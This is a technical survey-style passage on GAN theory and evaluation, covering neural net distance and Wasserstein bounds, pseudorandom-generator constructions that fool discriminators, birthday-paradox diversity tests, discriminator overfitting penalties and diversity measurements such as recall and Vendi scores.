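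If F also has small Rademacher complexity, the distance between samples is close to the true one, and the inequalities extend to

γ_L(W(μ, ν)) ≲ d_F(μ, ν) ≈ d_F(μ̂, ν̂) ≲ γ_U(W(μ, ν))

A small measured distance now implies a small Wasserstein distance W, which limits mode collapse. Suppose modes with total probability w lie at least r away from everything the generator produces. That mass has to travel at least r, so W is at least wr. If W = 0.02 and r = 1, the missed modes can hold at most 2 per cent of the total probability. By the last inequality, if the measured distance stays large during training, the generator is far from μ.

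### Gaussians and single neurons

In the simplest case, the generator class consists of Gaussians whose means have length at most D and whose standard deviation in every direction lies between σ_min and σ_max. The discriminators are single ReLU neurons, max{v·x + b, 0}, with v of length at most 1 and |b| at most D. Theorem 3.1 of Bai and colleagues gives

κ W(μ, ν) ≲ d_F(μ, ν) ≤ W(μ, ν), where κ = σ_min / (σ_max √d)

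The upper bound holds because every such neuron is 1-Lipschitz. The lower bound holds because two Gaussians can differ only in mean and covariance, and single neurons respond to both.

A single neuron can detect a difference between the two means. A linear score is the difference of two neurons, since t = max{t, 0} − max{−t, 0}. Along the line joining the means, the average linear scores differ by the full distance between the means, so the averages of at least one of the two neurons differ by at least half that distance.

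For the covariances, we choose a direction v and put the neuron's kink midway between the two projected means. If the means coincide, the neuron's average output on a Gaussian with standard deviation s is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s, so the two averages differ by about 0.4 times the difference in standard deviation. If the means differ, the correct sign of v makes the gap at least this large.

The factor √d appears because a neuron measures one direction at a time, while the Wasserstein distance adds up the differences in all directions. For example, doubling every point's distance from the origin turns N(0, I) into N(0, 4I), and in 100 dimensions this moves the mass an average distance of about 10. The best single neuron separates the two distributions by only 0.4.

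This loss is small compared with the one for arbitrary distributions, where Zhang and colleagues, using the same neurons, could bound the Wasserstein distance only by the neural net distance to the power 2/(d + 3). Between Gaussians the power is 1. Suppose the class contains all Gaussians with means of length at most 1 and standard deviations between 1/√d and 2/√d. This includes N(0, I/d), for which the Wasserstein distance between samples is useless. For 64 by 64 colour images, with constants dropped, about 44 million samples are enough to control the Wasserstein distance between the distributions to within 0.1, while comparing the samples directly in Wasserstein distance fails even with 10^100 samples.

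Mixtures of Gaussians, the usual toy model of mode collapse, need slightly larger discriminators. Bai and colleagues consider components with unit variance and centres within D of the origin. Their discriminators are differences of two log densities, which a network with one hidden layer can compute. They prove that W² is at most (D² + 1) times d_F, so W is at most 0.32 when D = 3 and d_F = 0.01. For a fixed D, the required sample size grows roughly in proportion to the dimension and to the number of components.

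### Generators that a network can invert

The mixture result suggests that, for any generator class, F should contain log μ − log ν for every pair of distributions μ and ν in the class. By the identity that Zhang and colleagues used, d_F(μ, ν) is then at least the sum of the KL divergences between μ and ν in the two directions.

The recipe is practical only if a network of moderate size can compute the log density of the generator's output. Bai and colleagues show that one can when the generator is invertible. They consider generators with ℓ layers and square weight matrices. Neither a weight matrix nor its inverse stretches any vector by more than a fixed factor. The activation function σ is smooth, and its slope lies between a positive constant and 1, as in a smoothed leaky ReLU. The seed is Gaussian, with a standard deviation between δ and 1 in each coordinate. If δ is small and most coordinates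 have standard deviation δ, the data lie close to a lower-dimensional surface.

The density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log ν(x) = log φ(G⁻¹(x)) + log |det ∂G⁻¹(x)/∂x|

where φ is the density of the seed. As a one-dimensional example, let G multiply negative seeds by 1/2 and leave positive ones alone. The output −1 comes from the seed −2, where the standard Gaussian density is 0.054. Since G squeezes that half of the line to half its length, the density at −1 is twice as high, 0.108.

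By Lemma 4.1, a network with ℓ + 1 layers and about ℓd² parameters computes log ν. The inverse G⁻¹ is an ℓ-layer network with activation σ⁻¹. One more layer squares the recovered seed coordinates, which gives the Gaussian term. The Jacobian determinant is a product of the determinants of the weight matrices and the slopes of σ⁻¹ at the hidden units, so its logarithm is a constant plus a sum of terms that the network can compute from values it has already computed. Each discriminator is the difference of two such networks and has at most ℓ + 2 layers.

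For these discriminators, Theorem 4.2 states that

W(μ, ν)² ≲ KL(μ‖ν) + KL(ν‖μ) ≤ d_F(μ, ν) ≲ (√d / δ²) · (W(μ, ν) + d e^(−10d))

The first inequality uses a result of Bobkov and Götze that W² is at most a constant times the KL divergence if every 1-Lipschitz function of the data has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The data have this property because they are a Lipschitz function of a Gaussian seed. The last inequality needs a limit on the discriminators' slopes. These slopes grow with the length of x, so the proof cuts off the rare points far from the origin, which contribute the tiny final term.

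Corollary 4.4 adds the sampling error. If training reaches an expected distance of ε_train between the real sample and fresh generated samples, then with high probability

W(μ, ν) ≲ √(ε_train + ε_gen), where ε_gen = √(d⁴ log m / (δ⁴ m))

The corollary applies to generators with exponentially many modes. If the right-hand side is small enough, the trained generator's output must include most of those modes. The corollary assumes a small ε_train, and Bai and colleagues leave open how to reach one efficiently.

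The factor d⁴ is the product of the number of parameters, of order d², and the square of the log density's typical size, which is of order d. For 32 by 32 colour images, d = 3,072 and d⁴ is about 9 × 10^13. With δ = 1 and all constants dropped, an ε_gen of 0.1 requires about 4 × 10^17 samples, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Lowering δ to 0.1 raises this to about 4 × 10^21 samples.

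An ε_gen of 0.1 is a strict target, because data with unit variance in every coordinate have a typical length of √d, or about 55. Allowing W to be a tenth of that length reduces the requirement to about 3 × 10^12 samples, which is still far too many. The result is valuable because the bound is polynomial in d. At the general rate of m^(−1/d), a Wasserstein error of 0.1 would take 10^3,072 samples.

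### Data on a thin surface

An invertible generator needs as many seed coordinates as pixels, and its density is positive everywhere. Natural images probably lie near a surface of much lower dimension. In that case, the KL divergence is typically infinite and the proof above fails.

Bai and colleagues therefore also study injective generators, which turn k seed coordinates into d > k pixels and never send two seeds to the same image. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation β to both distributions, which gives them densities, and define

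d̃_F(μ, ν) = min over β of √( d_F(μ^β, ν^β) + β log(1/β) )

where μ^β and ν^β are the noisy versions. The second term is the price of the noise.

The log density of a noisy image x is now the logarithm of an integral over all the seeds that could have produced it. Their discriminator first runs an approximate inverse of the generator to find the most likely seed. It then replaces the exponent near that seed by a quadratic function, for which the integral is easy to compute. A network of size polynomial in d and 1/β can carry out these steps. Theorem 4.5 states that

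W(μ, ν) ≲ d̃_F(μ, ν) ≲ poly(d) · W(μ, ν)^(1/6) + e^(−Ω(d))

where poly(d) is an unspecified polynomial in d. A small d̃_F still guarantees a small Wasserstein distance, so the protection against mode collapse survives. The upper bound is weak. A generator with a Wasserstein distance of 10^(−6) could have a d̃_F of 0.1 times a polynomial in d, so an excellent generator might look poor.

### Experiments and the blame for low diversity

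Bai and colleagues trained small Wasserstein GANs on two curves in the plane, a circle and a spiral called the Swiss roll. Both networks had two hidden layers of 50 ordinary ReLU units, so none of the theorems applied. During training, they estimated the neural net distance with a separate discriminator trained from scratch and the Wasserstein distance from fresh batches, a reliable method in two dimensions. Both distances were large after 500 iterations and fell together. After 10,000 iterations, the generator was very close to the true curve.

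A further experiment used data from a random invertible network in ten dimensions, where the KL divergence can be computed. With the discriminators of Lemma 4.1, the divergence started between about 10 and 30 and fell below 1 in the best run. Two Gaussians with unit variance have a divergence of 1 when their means are 1.4 apart, so the match was good but not exact. The neural net distance followed the KL divergence much more closely than the training loss did.

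The design of the discriminators seems to matter little here. For pairs of slightly different generators, the correlation between the logarithms of the neural net distance and the KL divergence was 0.73 with the designed discriminators and 0.75 with plain fully connected ones. But the plain ones did somewhat worse across training runs.

From these results, Bai and colleagues conjecture that real GANs lack diversity because training does not minimize the distance properly, not because there are too few samples. In their own runs, training with clipped weights gave both a worse KL divergence and a worse neural net distance than training with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient, so the optimizer had not found the minimum. Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment on images also fits this explanation, since a freshly trained discriminator easily rejected a trained GAN's output.

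The evidence does not settle the matter. In the ten-dimensional experiment, the data came from the generator's own class, which removes the modelling error. With photographs, the distance would also stay large if the generator could not match μ. Grover and colleagues found that GAN training on real images made the likelihood much worse, which Bai and colleagues take as a sign that no invertible network generates real images.

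### Pseudorandom generators

The generator probably has to be restricted in some way. Bai and colleagues justify their restriction by noting that arbitrary networks can probably compute pseudorandom functions, which no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from random ones. In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li, Li and Meka (2022) proved a precise result of this kind for GANs.

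A pseudorandom generator (PRG) is a fixed procedure that stretches k random bits into d > k bits that look random to every efficient test. The survey *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) gives the standard definition, in which two distributions are indistinguishable at size s and error ε if, for every Boolean circuit with at most s gates, the probabilities of outputting 1 on the two distributions differ by at most ε. This is the same as requiring d_F to be at most ε, with circuits in place of neural networks. Even two distributions with no outcome in common can be indistinguishable if s is limited.

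With k = 50 and d = 200, a PRG can produce at most 2^50 of the 2^200 possible strings, or about 10^15 out of 10^60. A test with unlimited computing power could list all the outputs and recognize them. A PRG is secure if no test of polynomial size does noticeably better than guessing at telling its outputs from uniformly random strings.

Nobody has proved that PRGs exist, and a proof would settle the P versus NP problem. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that cryptographic PRGs exist if and only if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern cryptography depends on them.

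Chen and colleagues need a stronger assumption, that local PRGs exist. In a local PRG, each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed is. For a seed of k bits, the output length must grow at least like k^c for some c > 1, and every polynomial-size circuit's advantage over guessing must shrink faster than any power of 1/k. Goldreich proposed the best-known candidate. It fixes a small random set of seed positions for each output bit, then applies the same simple rule to the bits in each set.

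Locality limits the neural network's Lipschitz constant. One can turn any PRG into a ReLU network, but without locality the constant may grow exponentially with the depth of the PRG's circuit. The generator would then belong to a more powerful class than its discriminators, which would make the result much less surprising.

The evidence for the assumption is that several broad families of attack, including linear-algebraic and statistical-query algorithms, provably fail against Goldreich's candidate. Other researchers rely on similar assumptions. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), for example, uses an assumption about Goldreich's generator to prove that learning networks with a single hidden layer can be hard.

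*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) weakened confidence in unproved hardness assumptions by reporting that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. This does not by itself break local PRGs, which only have to resist circuits of polynomial size. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial.

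### From random bits to a GAN generator

Chen and colleagues build their generator in three steps.

The construction first uses bits for both the seed and the output. Each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, so a ReLU network of fixed size can compute it. Suppose a polynomial-size ReLU discriminator had noticeably different average scores on the generator's output and on truly random strings. Then some threshold on its score would distinguish the two with noticeable advantage, and a polynomial-size circuit could run that test. This would break the pseudorandom generator, so no such discriminator exists.

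The output is nevertheless far from uniform. With bits written as −1 and 1, any two different strings are at least 2 apart, which gives a lower bound of almost 2 on the Wasserstein distance. For k = 50 and d = 200, a counting argument shows that at least 98 per cent of all strings differ from every possible output in more than 40 positions, so the Wasserstein distance is above 12. For comparison, two random strings are typically about 20 apart.

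The construction produces continuous outputs by treating blocks of bits as binary fractions. Ten bits give one of 1,024 evenly spaced numbers, whose distribution is within 0.001 of the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. These numbers then go into a network H. The target μ is the distribution that H produces from truly uniform numbers, so another network can generate μ exactly. Attaching H to the input of a discriminator that worked on H's output would give a discriminator that works on the bits.

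The output still has at most 2^k distinct values, so it is far from μ if μ is "diverse", meaning that every distribution on 2^k or fewer points is at least a constant distance from μ. This is a mild condition. For example, the uniform distribution on the 3,072-dimensional unit cube is at least 1/2 away from every distribution on up to 10^3,428 points. Chen and colleagues also prove that leaky ReLU networks with random weights have diverse output, with high probability, if each layer is at least 10 per cent wider than the one before.

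The last step replaces the random bits in the seed with Gaussian numbers. A two-unit ReLU ramp, like those in the selector of Arora and colleagues, sends every number above ξ to 1 and every number below −ξ to −1. For k = 50 and ξ = 0.001, the chance that at least one seed coordinate falls between −ξ and ξ is at most 4 per cent. The output is no longer discrete, but it stays close in Wasserstein distance to the output of the discrete generator, and therefore far from μ.

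The resulting generator has constant depth if H does, and its size and Lipschitz constant are polynomial. For any fixed polynomial limits on the discriminators' size, depth and Lipschitz constant, one can build the generator so that every such discriminator's average scores on μ and ν differ by at most a chosen inverse power of k. Yet the Wasserstein distance between μ and ν stays above a positive constant.

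This holds for μ itself, so more training data would not help. Unlike the generator that stores a short list, this one can also be much smaller than the discriminators it fools. However, the theorem is asymptotic and gives no figure for a network of a specific size, such as 25 million parameters.

To test the construction, Chen and colleagues used Goldreich's candidate with 50 seed bits and 200 output bits. Its rule combines the parity of three bits with the AND of two others. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of 200 units, to separate the output from random strings. On test data, the loss of all four stayed above the value for guessing throughout training. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training may not have found the best discriminator, so the experiment shows only that standard methods failed.

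### Why a proof without assumptions is out of reach

Chen and colleagues show that it would be a breakthrough in complexity theory to prove, without the cryptographic assumption, that some generator fools all discriminators of moderate size. This holds even for quite weak discriminators. For a breakthrough, it would be enough to give an explicit generator that turns k uniform numbers into order k log k numbers, and to prove that it fools all ReLU networks of constant depth and slightly more than linear size.

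A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a limit and −1 otherwise. The two-unit ramp can imitate such a gate, so ReLU discriminators can compute whatever threshold circuits of similar size and depth can. After rounding, a generator that fools the discriminators is therefore a PRG against those circuits. On an even mixture of the generator's outputs and random strings, no such circuit could decide whether a string is a possible output much better than by guessing. This decision problem would then be an explicit hard problem for threshold circuits, which by earlier work would separate the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹, something nobody has managed to do.

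Complexity theorists are still far from that. Chen and colleagues cite a 1997 lower bound of only slightly more than n wires for computing the parity of n bits at constant depth. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), proving super-polynomial lower bounds for general constant-depth threshold circuits remains a central open problem. Smooth activations make the task harder still. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the 1997 parity bound fails for sigmoid networks with three or more layers. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) proves a bound slightly above linear for circuits whose gates have at most two inputs, but the problem it considers is easy for threshold circuits, so the result does not help here.

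### Invertibility separates the two results

Bai and colleagues prove that polynomial-size discriminators can guarantee closeness in Wasserstein distance when a moderate-size network can invert the generator. Chen and colleagues show that, without this condition, polynomial-size discriminators probably cannot guarantee closeness in general.

A discriminator of the kind in Lemma 4.1 contains the inverse of a generator, but no efficient network can invert a PRG. If one could, a discriminator would recover a candidate seed from each string, run the generator on it and check whether it reproduced the string. The PRG's outputs would pass and almost all random strings would fail. The construction also violates the assumptions more visibly, since the ramp sends all seeds above ξ to the same value.

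Bai and colleagues require the generator to be invertible, but they also have to limit how much the inverse can stretch distances. Without this limit, one could make a generator formally invertible by adding an exponentially small multiple of the seed to its output. The seed would then be recoverable in principle, but only a discriminator with an enormous slope could detect the added term.

Ordinary image generators do not satisfy these conditions. DCGAN turns 100 random numbers into 12,288 pixel values, so its weight matrices are not square. Its last layer reduces 131,072 hidden values to the 12,288 pixel values, so that layer cannot be one-to-one by itself. The generator as a whole may still send different seeds to different images, but Theorem 4.5 requires every layer to be invertible on its range, with bounds on the inverse. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees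 of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) points out that Bai and colleagues' results require square, full-rank matrices and an invertible activation, and instead proves convergence in Wasserstein distance for explicitly specified architectures.

An image generator that fails the conditions is not necessarily pseudorandom. Chen and colleagues think natural GAN training is quite unlikely ever to produce their generator, and they suggest that training itself may avoid such solutions. No theorem yet covers generators that are neither provably invertible nor deliberately built to resist inversion.

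Most later statistical work does not match the discriminators to the generator. *A Wasserstein perspective of Vanilla GANs* (2024) restricts the original GAN to Lipschitz discriminators, and its bound includes the error in approximating the best such discriminator. *Wasserstein GANs are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* caps the number of derivatives its discriminators must have at half the dimension. Requiring more would not improve the rate, because the sampling error cannot fall faster than m^(−1/2).

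Chen and colleagues also question whether closeness in Wasserstein distance is the right goal. Their 50-bit generator has about 10^15 possible outputs, so the first repeat is expected only after tens of millions of samples. If no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a generator from the real distribution, its output should work as well as real data for every practical purpose.

*Generative Models of Huge Objects* (2023) adopts a goal of this kind for very large objects, such as functions with too many values to write down. It seeks a model that a given class of tests cannot distinguish from one unknown true object. The paper proves that such a model can be learned efficiently only if the class of tests is itself efficiently learnable. The model and the algorithm that builds it also need at least roughly as much computing power as the tests, whereas Chen and colleagues' generator can be much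 weaker than the discriminators it fools.

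## Measurements of diversity and generalization in trained GANs

In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) found near-identical images in batches of a few hundred samples from GANs trained on photographs. They used the batch sizes to estimate how many different images each generator could produce. By comparison, the pseudorandom generator of Chen and colleagues, which has a 50-bit seed, would repeat itself only after tens of millions of samples.

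### The birthday paradox test

In a group of 23 people, two share a birthday with probability just over one half, although there are 365 possible days. The 23 people form 253 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of a match. A generator with N equally likely outputs behaves in the same way. A batch of M samples contains about M²/2 pairs, and the probability of at least one match is about

1 − exp(−M²/(2N))

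If a distribution is uniform over N items, the probability that a batch of M samples contains a duplicate is about one half when N = M²/(2 log 2), or about 0.72 M². A batch of roughly √N samples is therefore enough to estimate N.

Arora and Zhang draw a batch of M samples, use a program to pick out the 20 or so most similar pairs, and check by eye whether any pair shows the same image twice. They repeat this with new batches to estimate how often a batch of that size contains a duplicate. A person has to make the final judgment because the seed is continuous, so two outputs almost never match in every pixel, and small changes in lighting or pose can mislead an automatic measure. The program is needed because a batch of 400 contains 79,800 pairs, too many to check by hand.

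Arora and Zhang tested DCGAN, a three-component MIX+DCGAN mixture, and ALI, an encoder-decoder GAN, on CelebA faces. Plain pixel distance worked well enough to find candidate duplicates because the faces are centred and aligned.

| GAN | Batch size with a duplicate at least half the time | Support, rounded to M² | Support if outputs are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | about 400 | 160,000 | 115,000 |
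| MIX+DCGAN | about 400 | 160,000 | 115,000 |
| ALI | about 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 720,000 |

The paper uses the rounded figures. It also reports that, for the first two models, 90 per cent of batches of 640 contained duplicates. The formula gives 83 per cent for N = 115,000, and a rate of 90 per cent corresponds to N = 89,000, so the two measurements agree fairly well.

DCGAN appeared to produce fewer distinct faces than the roughly 200,000 photographs in its training set. Arora and Zhang nevertheless concluded that it was not just memorizing that set. Corollary 3.2 allows this kind of failure, in which the generator produces only a limited set of images that need not come from the training data.

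Pixel distance did not work on the more varied pictures of CIFAR-10, so the test there compared features from a trained classifier. DCGAN's most similar pairs were mostly shapeless blobs, so the test used a Stacked GAN instead, the best-scoring model on that dataset at the time, and treated each class separately. Duplicates appeared more than half the time in batches of 50 for automobiles and frogs, 100 for cats and trucks, 200 for horses, 300 for dogs, and 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. If outputs within a class are equally likely, the generator could produce about 1,800 different frogs and 180,000 different ships. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 pictures of each class, so by this estimate the generator had less variety than the data in two classes and more in the other eight. The training images closest to the duplicates looked quite different from them.

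The results on three million LSUN bedroom photographs were inconclusive. The most similar pairs from a DCGAN were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, and the other pairs did not look alike. Arora and Zhang counted 43 corrupted images in a batch of 900, or about 5 per cent. A defect this rare adds at most about 0.05 to the neural net distance, however severe it is, so removing it would improve the training objective only slightly.

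### How far to trust the estimates

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the birthday calculation assumes equally likely outputs. In general, the frequency of duplicates depends on the probability that two samples match, Σ P(x)², where P(x) is the probability of output x. The inverse, 1/Σ P(x)², equals N when all N outputs are equally likely and is smaller otherwise.

Arora and Zhang give an extreme example, a generator that produces one image with probability 10 per cent and otherwise chooses evenly among a huge number of images. Twenty samples contain that image at least twice with probability 61 per cent, so the test would suggest that the generator has a tiny support even though its support is huge. They argue that such a generator has still failed. This is reasonable here, but real data are uneven too, and a generator that matched their distribution exactly would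 also produce extra duplicates. The test can show that a generator concentrates its output, but not how many rare images it can also produce.

Their first theorem makes the argument more general. If N images carry a total probability of ρ, a batch of M contains a duplicate with probability at least 1 − exp(−M²ρ/(2N)). (The exponent should contain ρ² instead of ρ, because both samples have to fall among the N images. The difference is small when ρ is close to 1.)

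The other weak point is the human judge. Arora and Zhang regard their estimates as upper bounds because a better program could only find more duplicates. But a lenient judge might accept two merely similar faces as duplicates, which would make the estimates too low. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* objects that human judgement gives the method high variance and bias.

Automated versions avoid this problem, but their estimates depend on what counts as the same image. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) used FaceNet, a face-recognition network, to decide whether two pictures show the same face. Batches of 250 contained a match more than half the time, which gives an estimated support of about 60,000, three times the size of the training set. *GAIT* (2019) counts two images as a match if they are closer than a threshold distance. On 1,000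 real handwritten digits, its chosen threshold gave an estimate of about 10, which reflects the number of digits rather than the variety of ways to write them.

Running the test on real photographs would show how strict the judge was, but the 2017 paper reports no such control. A judge who counted any two photographs of the same person as a match would find matches even in small batches of real data. CelebA has photographs of about 11,000 people, so if each person had the same number of photographs, a batch of 124 would include two of the same person about half the time.

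The sample of models was also small, with three GANs on faces and one on CIFAR-10. Arora and Zhang tried to include variational autoencoders, an older type of generative model, but the faces these models generated were too blurry to judge. In *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks*, Odena (2019) nevertheless thought the evidence for low support was good. He suggested using GANs mainly for perceptual tasks, such as image editing, where missing part of the distribution does little harm.

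### Whether the theory predicts these numbers

For a million-parameter discriminator and ε = 0.1, Corollary 3.2 gave a list of 1.6 billion images, about 14,000 times longer than the estimate of 115,000 for DCGAN. The estimate is consistent with the corollary, which gives a sufficient length and does not predict where training ends, but it does not confirm the corollary. By the same formula, 115,000 images are enough only against discriminators with up to about 160 parameters, whereas a standard DCGAN discriminator has several million.

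The corollary's dependence on size is easier to compare with experiments, because the sufficient length grows almost in proportion to the number of parameters. Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs on faces with discriminators of eight widths, from 16 to 128 channels in the first layer, and kept other settings fixed. The widest discriminator had about 64 times as many parameters as the narrowest. The estimated support grew nearly in proportion to discriminator size and then levelled off, perhaps because useful extra capacity would also have required more layers. They called this a crude first test and said it needed more extensive experiments.

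We would expect this trend if training stopped at roughly the shortest list of samples the discriminator could not reject. A larger discriminator may also give the generator better gradients, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Discriminator size is not the only factor, since ALI's estimated support was six times larger than DCGAN's with a discriminator of about the same size.

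Limited discriminator capacity also seems unlikely to explain such short lists. Gulrajani and colleagues found that a freshly trained convolutional network still gave a list of a million real images a worse score than a GAN's samples. A discriminator trained to its optimum should therefore be able to penalize a list of 115,000. This fits Bai and colleagues' conjecture that incomplete optimization causes the lack of diversity. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a GAN's near-duplicates differ slightly from each other, and these small variations make a list harder for a network to memorize.

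### Testing with a fresh discriminator

Duplicates do not show whether the images are realistic or whether their proportions are right. A more direct approach is to estimate the neural net distance itself by training a new discriminator after the generator is finished. The original discriminator gives a poor estimate because it has adapted to the generator throughout training and may have memorized training images.

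*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* describes an evaluation that splits the held-out real images into two parts and trains a new discriminator to separate the first part from generated images. It then scores the discriminator on the second part and a fresh batch of generated images. The discriminator was not trained on these images, so it cannot raise its score by memorizing them. The measured gap is then a lower bound on d_F(μ, ν), up to sampling error.

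Gulrajani and colleagues instead trained and scored the network on the same test images. This biases the distance upwards, although their check against a much larger test set suggested that the bias does not change the ranking of models. Beating a well-trained GAN takes far more stored images under their network-based distances than under the Inception Score or FID, the two scores reported in most papers that compare GANs. On ImageNet, 32 stored images are enough under the Inception Score and 1,024 under FID, while even the smaller network requires tens of thousands.

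The same method can reveal overfitting during training. In one experiment, a GAN with 18 million parameters was trained on 50,000 ImageNet images. Every 2,000 iterations, training stopped and new networks were trained from scratch to measure the generator's distance from the training images and from two separate test sets. Over 300 evaluations, all three distances fell steadily, but a substantial gap opened between the training and test distances. The generator had therefore moved closer to its own training images than to the true distribution. Because each new network started from scratch, the gap could not come from what the original discriminator had memorized.

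On CIFAR-10, the GAN's samples were closer to the test images than the training set was. The training set's distance was 14.62, while two other models were farther away: PixelCNN++, which generates pixels one at a time, at 16.17, and a variational autoencoder at 18.11. The comparison may have favoured the GAN, because the network that measured the distance had an objective closely resembling the one the GAN had trained on.

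Odena also objects that a small defect in every generated image can dominate the result. For example, some upsampling layers leave a faint checkerboard pattern, and a network that detects it can reject them all. The distance would then be large even if the generator had all the variety of the real data.

### Discriminators that do not generalize

*Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) studies generalization in the discriminator rather than the generator, and attributes mode collapse to the discriminator's failure to generalize.

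Even when ν = μ, a powerful enough discriminator can score every real training image 1 and every generated one 0, whereas D* equals 1/2 everywhere. Training pushes the discriminator towards the 0 and 1 scores because generated images are always labelled fake, however good they are, so more of the labels become misleading as the generator improves. In an example with two Gaussians in the plane, a small network overfitted in this way even when the sample was large enough to describe both distributions well.

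A network with one hidden layer and about d(m + n) parameters, where d is the dimension of the data, can provably separate any m real points from n generated ones. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, that is about 300 million parameters, though deeper networks may need far fewer.

Such a discriminator gives the generator bad directions. Suppose its scores on real and generated points always differ by at least ε. When a generated point y comes close to a real point x, the score has to change by ε over the short distance between them, so its average slope along the way is at least

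ε / ‖x − y‖

With ε = 0.2 and a distance of 0.01, the slope is 20. One gradient this steep can outweigh all the others in a batch. The update then moves many generated points towards x, which looks like mode collapse.

Thanh-Tung and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the discriminator's objective:

λ E[‖∇D(x̃)‖²], where x̃ = αx + (1 − α)y

Here ∇D is the gradient of the score with respect to the image, x is a real image, y is a generated one, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty pushes the slope towards zero along the lines between real and generated images, which is the correct slope when ν = μ, because D* is then constant. With λ = 0, the discriminator is trained only to separate the samples. With a very large λ, it gives almost the same score to every image, so it generalizes almost perfectly but barely distinguishes real images from generated ones.

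The paper compares this with two common alternatives. The usual penalty for Wasserstein GANs pushes the slope of the discriminator's score towards 1, which still allows the scores of two images to differ by as much as the distance between them. In high dimensions that distance is large, so the discriminator can still overfit. The other penalty flattens the score only at the sample points, and the discriminator can satisfy it by being flat there and steep in between.

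In experiments, the new penalty made training much more robust. On handwritten digits, with five discriminator updates per generator update, only the GAN with this penalty learned anything in 10,000 iterations, and it produced recognizable digits after 1,000. On ImageNet, the GAN with the new penalty had a consistently higher Inception Score than the one with the penalty at sample points, and both scored far higher than the Wasserstein GAN.

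This is good evidence of stability but weaker evidence of generalization, since a generator with 32 stored images can get a high Inception Score. On a ring of eight Gaussian clusters, their GAN produced points in all the clusters and on the ring between them. They count the points between clusters as a sign of good generalization, although the real distribution has almost no probability there.

### R3GAN and its contemporaries

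R3GAN, published by Huang and colleagues in 2025, penalizes the discriminator's slope at real and generated images but not between them. According to Thanh-Tung and colleagues, such a penalty cannot help the discriminator generalize. It was enough to keep training stable, whereas training diverged with a penalty on real images alone. The earlier comparison of 693 and 1,000 modes showed that mode coverage depended on the relativistic loss.

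The final R3GAN also found all 1,000 modes of StackedMNIST and matched their proportions more closely than any other GAN in the comparison. DCGAN found 99 modes, StyleGAN2 found 940, and a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty found 959. DDGAN, which uses a GAN to take a few large denoising steps, also found all 1,000. But a generator that can produce only 1,000 images, one per mode, could get a perfect count, so the benchmark is of little use for measuring supports as large as those Arora and Zhang estimated.

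For photographs, Huang and colleagues report recall, the fraction of real images that lie in the region the generated images cover. This region consists of a ball around each generated image, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest generated neighbour. Both R3GAN and the diffusion models had higher recall than older GANs.

| Dataset | R3GAN | Older GAN | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.57 | StyleGAN-XL, 0.47 | – |
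| FFHQ faces, 256 by 256 | 0.49 | StyleGAN2, 0.43 | – |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 | 0.63 | – | ADM, comparable |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 0.59 | BigGAN-deep, 0.48 | about 0.63 |

By 2022, the gap in diversity between GANs and diffusion models was already small on easy data. In the CIFAR-10 results of *StudioGAN* (2022), StyleGAN2-ADA had a recall of 0.69 and the diffusion model DDPM had 0.67. Both had a coverage of 0.93. Coverage, another measure of diversity, is the fraction of real images that have a generated image nearby, where "nearby" is defined by the distances between real images. The two measures can disagree. In the same benchmark, the GAN ReACGAN was generally less diverse than BigGAN by recall but more diverse by coverage.

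### Real data are still more diverse

Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, compared the diversity of generated and real images using the Vendi score, which does not need a reference set. For n images, the score is computed from the n × n matrix of pairwise similarities k, where k is 1 for identical images. Dividing this matrix by n and taking the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues gives the score. It is 1 if all the images are identical and n if every pair of different images has similarity 0, so it acts as an effective number of different images.

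A related score, RKE, is directly connected to the birthday test. For a whole distribution it equals 1/E[k(X, X′)²], where X and X′ are two independent samples and k is their similarity. If k were 1 for duplicates and 0 for all other pairs, this would be 1/Σ P(x)², the quantity that the birthday test estimates from duplicates. RKE in effect replaces the test's human judge with a graded similarity, computed here with a pretrained image network.

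| Dataset | Vendi score of real images | Best GAN | Best diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2,534 | StyleGAN-XL, 2,210 | ADM, 2,280 |
| FFHQ faces | 513 | StyleGAN-XL, 344 | LDM, 295 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 275 | Diffusion-Projected GAN, 204 | DDPM, 239 |

Every model in these comparisons scored below the real images. Diffusion models scored higher than GANs on ImageNet and bedrooms but lower on faces, so the choice between the two families seems to matter less than the gap between both of them and the real images.

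Farnia and colleagues also trained StyleGAN-XL on subsets of ImageNet:

| Training images | Recall | Coverage | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 2,203 |
| 500,000 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 1,432 |
| 100,000 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 255 |

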